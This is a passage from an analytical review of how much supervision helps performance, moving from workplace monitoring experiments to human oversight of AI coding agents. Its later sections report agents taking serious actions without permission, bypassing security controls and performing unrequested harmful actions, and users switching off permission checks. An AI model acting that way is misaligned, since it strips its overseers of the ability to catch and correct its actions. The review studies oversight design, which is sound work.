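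The game is therefore poor evidence for an inverted U, although people often cite it as a warning against control. Kosfeld and Falk call the effect of control on the supervisor's earnings "nonmonotonic", meaning that it changes direction. But performance falls when a little control replaces none and recovers as control gets stronger, which is an upright U rather than the inverted one the claim predicts.

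Even the fall is uncertain. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the low- and medium-control versions three times, with 364 participants in all. The results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. The three samples came from a standard student pool but differed in their demographics, so the reaction to a minimum may depend a good deal on who takes part.

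### Audits of strangers and acquaintances

This game has only two levels of control, a minimum or no minimum. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) let supervisors choose among eleven levels of monitoring, from no chance of an audit to certainty, so it is much better suited to finding a peak. It tested the economist Bruno Frey's prediction that monitoring would discipline workers who have an impersonal relationship with their supervisor but crowd out the motivation of those who have a personal one.

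The 182 participants in Lyon, mostly students of engineering, management and chemistry, did a real task. In each one-minute round, a worker clicked to uncover a hidden curve on a screen, and the height reached counted as output. Only fast steps cost points. Reaching the target height of 75 cost about 20 points on average, while anyone could reach 40 without spending points. The worker earned 100 points unless an audit found output below the target. Pay then dropped to 60 points, or to 20 if output was below 40.

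A worker who stopped at 40 therefore saved about 20 points but lost 40 if there was an audit. A selfish worker should meet the target only when the chance of an audit is at least 50%. But about a quarter of participants reached the target when they knew there would be no audit, and nearly a third did so when the chance was between 10% and 30%. These workers had some motivation of their own that monitoring could destroy.

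For ten rounds, participants had a new, anonymous partner each time. For the other ten, they kept the same partner, after spending five minutes asking each other about their siblings, hobbies and last summer holiday. They also sat side by side and knew they could discuss their decisions afterwards. Dickinson and Villeval also paid some supervisors 2.5 points for each unit of output and others a fixed fee.

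Average output among pairs of strangers rose fairly steadily with the chance of an audit. Pairs of acquaintances produced more on average than strangers at most audit probabilities up to 50%, but less at every probability above that. The acquaintances' output fell as monitoring increased, except when an audit was certain or nearly so. This is the closest result to an inverted U in the experiment, but the gap between acquaintances and strangers above 50% was significant only at the 14% level.

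The regression results are weaker still. When supervisors profited from output, each extra ten percentage points of audit chance was associated with 1.09 more units of output among strangers. Among acquaintances, the estimated increase was 1.10 units smaller, so almost zero. Acquaintances produced about 4.3 units more than strangers when there was no monitoring, and strangers caught up at an audit chance of about 40%. Monitoring acquaintances therefore appears to have neither raised nor lowered their output. The regression also fitted straight lines, so it couldn't have detected a peak.

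When supervisors received a fixed fee, monitoring raised output in both kinds of pair. Dickinson and Villeval suggest that workers didn't see a supervisor as greedy if the supervisor gained nothing from their effort. Workers also couldn't punish such a supervisor by doing less. The limited reversal therefore occurred only when the supervisor and worker had a personal relationship and the supervisor profited from the worker's effort.

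The slope may also have been flatter among acquaintances because supervisors chose the level of monitoring themselves and raised it after a round of low output. A supervisor who kept the same weak worker for ten rounds would therefore combine heavy monitoring with poor results, even if the monitoring did no harm. Among strangers, the weak worker had moved on by the next round. This may explain only part of the difference, because supervisors raised the chance of an audit by only about two percentage points for every ten units of missing output.

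The supervisors' earnings add little to the evidence against monitoring. In personal pairs, supervisors earned an average of 92.6 points when they didn't monitor and 68.0 when the chance of an audit was above 50%, but auditing at those levels cost at least 24 points, which is about the whole difference. Supervisors also gave up monitoring in only 53 of the 1,820 rounds, so the 92.6 average rests on very few cases.

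Dickinson and Villeval's conclusion varies between versions of *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* One abstract reports "no strong support for the crowding-out hypothesis", while the abstract of the 2008 journal article reports some evidence that monitoring crowds out effort above a certain threshold. The first, more cautious abstract fits the 2004 figures better, because the rise in effort is well supported but the fall is tentative and confined to one of the four combinations.

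Earlier evidence from outside the laboratory supported the same conclusion. Dickinson and Villeval describe a survey by Barkema in which managers who were monitored more closely worked shorter hours if the monitor was a chief executive and longer hours if it was an impersonal parent company. They don't consider the survey conclusive, because Barkema measured monitoring by how regular, specific and formal the managers' evaluations were, and hours alone don't measure effort well.

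### Behind a curtain

Workers may also perform worse under observation because they put effort into hiding what they do. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) found this at a factory in southern China owned by the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones. The factory floor was open from end to end, hat colours showed each person's role, and managers tracked output and defects in real time.

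Three Chinese-born students from Bernstein's team worked on the assembly lines for a month without telling their colleagues who they were. Their colleagues soon taught them the official method, to use whenever a manager was in sight, and a set of unofficial tricks that kept production moving. One student who used the operators' own method of sticking bar codes on metal covers estimated that it was at least four times as fast as the official one.

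Operators were paid a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They hid their improvements because explaining them to managers took time and required data they didn't have. Some line supervisors warned them when managers were coming. The open floor made this easier, because operators could see a manager from a long way off.

Bernstein then returned with two other students to run an experiment. He had planned to make the work more visible, but changed his mind when an operator said the line could be much more productive with curtains around it. For five months, curtains surrounded two of the 16 production lines, chosen at random. Each line had a day and a night shift, so the experiment compared four line-shifts behind curtains with 28 in the open.

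| Average defect-free units per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| In the open | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Bernstein puts the gain at up to 10–15%. His statistical models, which compare the change in output behind the curtains with the change elsewhere, give 15 to 25 extra units per hour, or roughly 7% to 12%. The gain lasted all five months, but the result comes from only two physical lines. Bernstein also couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output would drop, because the factory's busiest season had begun.

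Operators credited the gain about equally to three things. They could adjust the line when a part was faulty or a machine broke down, for example by helping a colleague who had fallen behind. They could try out new methods before having to defend them. And they no longer lost time to visitors or to performing for them. On one line, a supervisor had the computers' English error messages translated so that operators could fix simple faults without waiting for an engineer.

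Only the last of these depends directly on how people react to being watched. The other two come from a mismatch between the official procedure and conditions on the line. The same kind of mismatch affected Davis and colleagues' simulated company, and it could affect a robot whose supervisor enforced a rigid procedure.

However, the curtains removed only part of the supervision. Managers lost their constant view of how people worked, but they could still walk in, and they continued to set targets and track each line's output and defects electronically. The experiment therefore supports supervising results over supervising actions, which is close to preferring indirect control to direct control. It also compared only two levels of observation, both with substantial control. Bernstein observed the harm from too much watching but did not test a condition with so little that performance could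 suffer.

### A manager in the greenhouse

*Strategic Alignment of Leadership and Work Climate* (2025) reports the opposite result from a four-month field experiment at two flower growers in China. The greenhouse workers earned a fixed 100 yuan a day however much they did. The researchers took footage from cameras that the companies had installed months earlier and divided it into five-minute periods. This gave 5,851 observations of how long a worker took per unit of work and whether a manager was there.

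One company had a formal hierarchy and hired its workers on the open labour market. The other had grown out of a local network of growers and relied on trust and personal ties. In the formal company, workers finished a unit about 4.3 seconds (2.8%) faster when a manager was present, and the effect was as large in the afternoon as in the morning. In the network company, a manager's presence made no significant difference.

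The researchers conclude that supervision works when it fits the way an organisation already governs itself. In the network company, neighbours already watched one another and cared about their reputations, so a manager added little. When the researchers pooled the two companies, the effect of supervision disappeared, much as the effect of influence did when Ashcraft and colleagues averaged over accurate and faulty maps.

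Comparing two companies can't show that their form of organisation caused the difference, because they also differed in other ways. The average worker had about ten months of experience in the formal company and more than twelve years in the network company, so the network company's workers may have had less room to improve. Managers in the formal company mainly watched and gave instructions, while those in the network company demonstrated tasks and worked alongside their staff.

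The researchers randomised which workers were paired together, but managers followed their usual routines. The statistical model compares workers in the same place and period, which removes many differences in conditions. However, managers may still have chosen to stand near workers who were struggling, which would hide some of the benefit of their presence.

Under supervision, workers in the experiment sped up slightly at one company and kept about the same pace at the other. Neither group showed the significant slowdown that an inverted U would predict at high levels of control. But the experiment only compared having a manager present with having the manager absent, so closer supervision than the researchers observed could still be harmful.

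An earlier field experiment also suggests that the relationship with the employer matters. Dickinson and Villeval describe how Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues changed monitoring rates at call centres in 2002. Employees generally behaved as if they cheated when they could get away with it, and monitoring raised their performance, but those who thought their employer was fair didn't respond to the changes.

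### Teams that watch themselves

The neighbours in the network company supervised one another, but a team without a manager could have too little monitoring if its members don't do this. Langfred (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 71 self-managing teams of business students. Members of teams with high trust tended to monitor one another less. This harmed teams whose members also had a lot of individual autonomy, because nobody noticed when one person's work went wrong or didn't fit with the rest.

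Langfred's result supports the rising side of the curve, since the teams with the least monitoring and the most autonomy would probably have gained from more monitoring. It doesn't show that performance falls when monitoring is high. He also measured trust, autonomy and monitoring as they occurred in the teams instead of assigning them, so other differences between the teams may have contributed to the result. And the monitoring came from teammates. A supervisor might find the same errors but would know less about the work and affect morale differently.

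Teammates can raise performance just by being there. Bernstein cites Mas and Moretti's study of supermarket cashiers, who worked faster when a more productive colleague could see them directly. The curtains gave the operators privacy from managers, which also made them more visible to one another. They gathered round a problem at one station, talked more and put the line's actual output on screens inside the curtain. The gain may therefore have come partly from operators monitoring one another more, as well as from managers monitoring them less.

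Mutual control can also go too far. Khanagha, Volberda and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Dark Side of Agile Teams*, surveyed 97 self-managing software teams at a large American company, using separate questionnaires for team members, team leaders and managers higher up. Teams with more peer pressure produced less innovative work. This result and Langfred's do not together establish an inverted U, with too little mutual monitoring on the left and too much peer pressure on the right, because the two studies measured different things in different kinds of team and neither observed both sides.

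Khanagha and colleagues' findings on managers are more useful because they concern how outside control combines with a team's control of itself. Managers' focus on targets and results helped teams with high peer pressure and could hurt teams with low peer pressure. Frequent contact and guidance helped overall, especially when peer pressure was low. A manager deciding how much to intervene would therefore need to find out how much the team's members already control one another before choosing a form of control that suits them.

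### How many people one manager should have

The span of control, the number of people who report to one manager, is a simple measure of supervision that researchers can collect from thousands of organisations. A manager with four subordinates can give each of them more attention than a manager with sixteen, so a narrow span usually means the manager has more influence over each person.

The idea of a best span of control, or number of subordinates per manager, is old. Lyndall Urwick put the maximum at six, while Luther Gulick thought the right number would vary with the task, the technology and the place. Meier and Bohte argued in 2000 that the relation between span and performance could be an inverted U, in which each additional subordinate adds less to performance than the last, until the manager loses control and performance falls.

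This curve resembles the one that Crandall and colleagues found for teams of robots, and in both, the rising side may simply mean that more people do more work. If a researcher instead measures the whole organisation's performance after subtracting wages, a narrow span can look bad because it requires more managers, even if every worker does better under it. To show that too much control hurts, a study would have to find that individual workers do worse in small groups than in medium-sized ones.

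*Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* found the opposite. It reports that small supervisory spans improved performance because the people under those supervisors coordinated better. The paper presents this as a challenge to theories that expect modern organisations to do well with fewer supervisors. Getting an aircraft away on time requires several groups to work closely together under time pressure, so an available supervisor may be especially valuable in this job. The abstract reports no fall in performance at the narrowest spans studied.

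A much larger sample suggests that the optimum varies between teams. Gallup, the polling and consulting company, analysed engagement and performance in 92,252 teams from 104 organisations in 46 countries. It concludes that the ideal span of control depends on how engaged the team is, how much of their own work managers have to do, whether managers have a talent for managing, and whether they give regular and meaningful feedback. A single recommended number would ignore differences in how much supervision a manager can supply, which depends on their talent and other work, and in how much the team needs, which depends on its engagement.

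### Electronic monitoring

Software can watch every employee at once, so the supervisor's attention no longer limits how much monitoring is possible. If heavy monitoring usually did more harm than good, studies of electronic monitoring would probably show it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 workers. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but did find that it increases stress.

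The effects are small. In a separate 2022 meta-analysis, Siegel, König and Lazar estimated that electronic monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.11 with stress. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress among workers.

An average effect of zero on performance contradicts both managers who expect a large gain from monitoring and critics who expect a large loss. It doesn't rule out an inverted U, because most of this research only compares monitored workers with unmonitored ones. Gains from light monitoring could cancel losses from heavy monitoring, or gains in formal companies could cancel losses in those built on trust.

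Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was less invasive and employers were more open about it, although stress was higher whatever form the monitoring took. Changing the form of monitoring may therefore improve morale without changing output, and a study could find a level of monitoring that is best for morale even if studies find no best level for output.

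## Organisations that supervise automated systems and AI agents

A program that stocks shelves or sets prices doesn't lose motivation when people supervise it, as an employee might, so a company can study human control over it without that complication. The company can let people overrule the program in some shops or for some products, ignore their decisions elsewhere, and compare the profits.

### Merchants who overrule a stocking program

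Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's program forecast demand for each part in each store and picked out slow sellers for removal. The company's merchants, who decide what the stores carry, could overrule the program and did so more than half the time.

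George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. A retailer followed its merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

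Kesavan and Kushwaha think the merchants had information about new parts that wasn't available to the program. A new part has no sales history to base a demand forecast on. While a car is under warranty, its dealer does the repairs and buys the parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers find out early which parts are in demand and tell the merchants in conversation.

The trial compared only two levels of human control, but the results for different products suggest that a level in between would be best. If new products earn a tenth of the profit and overrides raise this part by 23%, the overall loss of 5.77% implies that overrides lower the profit on everything else by about 9%. The retailer would then earn 2.3% more by allowing overrides only on new products than by allowing none, and profit would peak when merchants controlled a tenth of the business. If the retailer instead gave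 merchants control over mature products first, profit would fall from the start.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar division at another large retailer. Managers improved on a forecasting model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make the forecasts worse when pressured by people with a stake in the result.

### Managers who cut prices

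*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing an intermediate level of human control. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, a program sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion closely, can order a bigger discount, but it has to be the same in every country.

The researchers used the company's own forecasts to rank the managers' price cuts by expected profit relative to the program's price. In the first trial, they blocked a random selection of the worse half for 15 days, without telling the managers. In the second, which covered about 650,000 products for 13 days, they blocked cuts from across the whole ranking.

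| Price cuts blocked | Effect of blocking on profit from the affected products |
|---|---|
| Worse half (first trial) | Rose by 237% |
| All (second trial) | No significant change |
| Worse half (second trial) | Rose, but not significantly |
| Better half (second trial) | Fell |

These results suggest that Zalando would do best to allow the better half of the cuts and block the rest. That policy would give managers more influence than full automation and less than they had. Huelden and colleagues inferred this from the separate results for each half and didn't test the policy against the two extremes.

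The 237% increase is less impressive than it looks. Without blocking, some products in that trial made a profit and others a loss, so the starting figure was probably close to zero and even a modest gain would be a large percentage of it. Two weeks is also a short time to judge price cuts, since managers sometimes make them to clear excess stock. Blocking all the cuts in the second trial reduced sales of the affected products by 39%, and the unsold clothes may have cost the company money later.

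Using the program's forecasts to decide which human corrections to accept is also somewhat circular. If a manager has spotted a trend that the forecasts miss, the ranking may place a good correction in the worse half. The ranking worked on average, but it might fail in the cases where human judgement is most valuable.

### How people supervise coding agents

Companies that sell AI agents can observe supervision on a much larger scale, but mostly without controlling it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which then asked for approval of every action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

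Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Experienced users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, so their influence fell with experience if measured by approvals but rose if measured by interruptions. Some of this difference may reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who dislike working with it are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

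Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Supervisors have fewer reasons to step in when an agent makes fewer mistakes, so this isn't evidence that intervening less improved the work.

People do not always supervise difficult work more closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. If so, the lower figure reflects how much supervision people can manage, which may be less than the work needs.

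### Approvals that catch little

Approval has little value if the supervisor hardly looks at the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless.

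A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more permission requests.

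Turan assumed this kind of decline in his model of approval fatigue, but even early in a session the testers caught a smaller share than his simulated reviewer did when most tired. However, the testers had less at stake than most real supervisors because they weren't working on their own code. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

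The automated check also stopped all but six of the commands that testers refused, so using both kinds of review would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. With the check in place, having a person approve every action would have added about half a percentage point of safety but caused a great many interruptions.

Requiring too many approvals can reduce people's control. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some time used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Gusto, a customer of Anthropic, adopted the automated check because engineers tired of approvals were drifting towards bypassing the checks. If a company demands approval of everything and its staff respond by switching the requests off, actual supervision may be highest when the official escalation rate is moderate.

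In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The time that supervision takes

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees turned instead to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing.

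*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of work and that, in interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the 80% as a share of delays rather than of session time, which would be a weaker finding. The summary's version fits better with *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), in which Hochstein also understood the report to mean that agents wait longer than they work.

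Agents may sit waiting even when supervision isn't excessive. Hochstein points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so it can make sense to start more agents than one person can attend to. The main loss is the employee's time, which the company could have used for other work.

### Failures that users report

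Usage data seldom show what supervisors missed, so Mittal, Neville and colleagues looked for complaints on Reddit for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). They collected 163,487 posts and used a language model to pick out 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

Agents that took serious actions without asking accounted for 4.2% of the cases, and agents that asked when they should have carried on accounted for 1.2%. The difference doesn't show that agents ask too rarely, because people post about incidents that annoy or alarm them, and they are more likely to post about a lost database than an unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of the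 users had experienced it.

Each participant read short scenarios about five of the 23 types of failure and rated them. Participants rated needless questions among the least serious, at 1.9 on a five-point scale, and bypassing security controls as the most serious, at 4.2. They also expected the more serious types, including serious actions taken without permission, to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). This is a problem for a supervisor on the loop, who can stop only the failures they notice.

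The ratings probably understate the harm of needless questions, because each rating describes a single incident. One question takes a few seconds to answer, but hundreds can lead a user to switch the questions off. The ratings may also make failures seem easier to notice than they are. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, but people who overlook a failure don't know they have experienced it.

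Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent may do, while those who had experienced one more often suggested checking its work or rewriting its instructions, which is a form of indirect control.

Many failures leave traces that a supervisor could find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, so a supervisor reading the record would often have had time to intervene. But the sample contained only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how many successful runs the same supervisor would have spoiled by reacting to false alarms.

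### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Even a supervisor who notices a problem must have the skill to deal with it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents erodes this skill, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. To judge an agent's work, people need attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task.
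2. They maintain these abilities by doing the task themselves, and an agent takes that practice away.
3. They then approve more on the strength of superficial signs, such as fluent writing or code that passes its tests.
4. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which makes careful checking rarer still.

The second step is that the better a system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency when they are needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

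Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and the studies they cite support some steps in their argument much better than others. The evidence for lost skill comes mainly from people who used AI for help with a task. One was an observational study of doctors who had worked with AI during colonoscopies, so something else may have changed at the same time. Another found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Connectivity isn't a measure of skill, and writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent.

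The cited evidence about attention is more relevant. It includes research on bored operators of unmanned vehicles and a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But lapses of attention aren't the same as lost skill. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, and a rested tester might well start the next at 17% again. A company could reduce fatigue by asking for fewer approvals, but employees who have lost a skill need to practise the task without AI.

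To show that oversight itself causes the damage, researchers would have to compare people who supervise agents closely with people who delegate the same tasks and barely check the work. If lack of practice is the cause instead, both groups should get worse at the task, and close supervisors might get worse more slowly because they still think about the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such comparison. *Looks Fine to Me* also gives some evidence in the other direction, since its participants resolved more silent defects in their second round of supervising an agent than in their first.

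The fourth step is a plausible warning about training, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a potential feedback loop. Their case therefore best supports the claim that relying heavily on agents makes people worse supervisors, and only weakly supports the claim that supervising agents has the same effect.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right about reliance, the best level of control will change over time. In the blended-judgement model, a supervisor whose judgement gets worse should have less control. A company that followed this rule would give its staff less and less to do, and their judgement would decline further. The company might use the best level of control for its staff at each point, yet end up worse off than if it had kept them in practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend regular work without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks. They also suggest planting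 known errors in an agent's output to check that supervisors are paying attention, though they warn that employers could misuse the results to monitor staff.

### What usage records cannot show

Records from deployed systems show how much supervision people chose, but not how the same work would have gone with more or less. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check submit about 25% more code changes than others, but the people who adopted it may already have been more productive or had more routine work. Wilmers and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same employees over time, and found that output rose as those employees adopted new AI tools. But an employee may adopt a tool just as a suitable project begins, and according to the Korean summary, adoption wasn't random.

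Safety records have the same weakness. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen between the two methods themselves. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary ones.

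Some levels of supervision hardly appear in the records. Few people would approve every step of a task that takes an agent hours, so there is little information about what happens when they do. A curve fitted to such data would be a guess at high levels of control, which is where the inverted-U claim predicts a fall.

### A trial that could show it

A company with many teams of coding agents could run a trial to fill this gap. Each team would have one human supervisor. The company would randomly assign each batch of tasks to one of five escalation rates, for example sending 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the agents' actions to the supervisor. An automated check would block irreversible actions at every rate, so that the batches without human review would be safe enough to run.

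The company should randomise whole batches because the supervisor divides their attention among the actions in a batch and the agents affect one another. Huelden and colleagues assigned groups of similar products together for a comparable reason, because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy a different pair. Each supervisor should work at every level in random order, with breaks between levels, so that differences in skill and fatigue don't distort the comparison.

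At the three middle levels, the software would select actions for review by estimated risk in half of the batches and at random in the other half. This would show whether a peak depends on picking the right actions, as the override experiments and simulations suggest.

Reviewers who don't know the escalation rate would later judge whether each task was done correctly. The company would also measure serious harms, hours of supervision and the share of planted errors that the supervisor caught. It should compare batches by the rate it assigned, even when supervisors skipped some reviews, because those who complete every review may be better supervisors than the rest. In the first MIT replanning experiment, the participants who followed the prompts were better supervisors than those who didn't.

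The trial would have to be large. Suppose 80% of tasks succeed at the best level and 75% at full review. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,100 tasks at each of the two levels, and more if tasks under the same supervisor tend to have similar outcomes. For a fall from 80% to 70%, about 290 tasks at each level would be enough.

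Batches that last a few days are too short to show whether supervisors lose their skills. To test that, the company would have to keep some supervisors at a fixed level for six months or longer, have others do part of the work by hand, and give everyone the same unaided test before and after.
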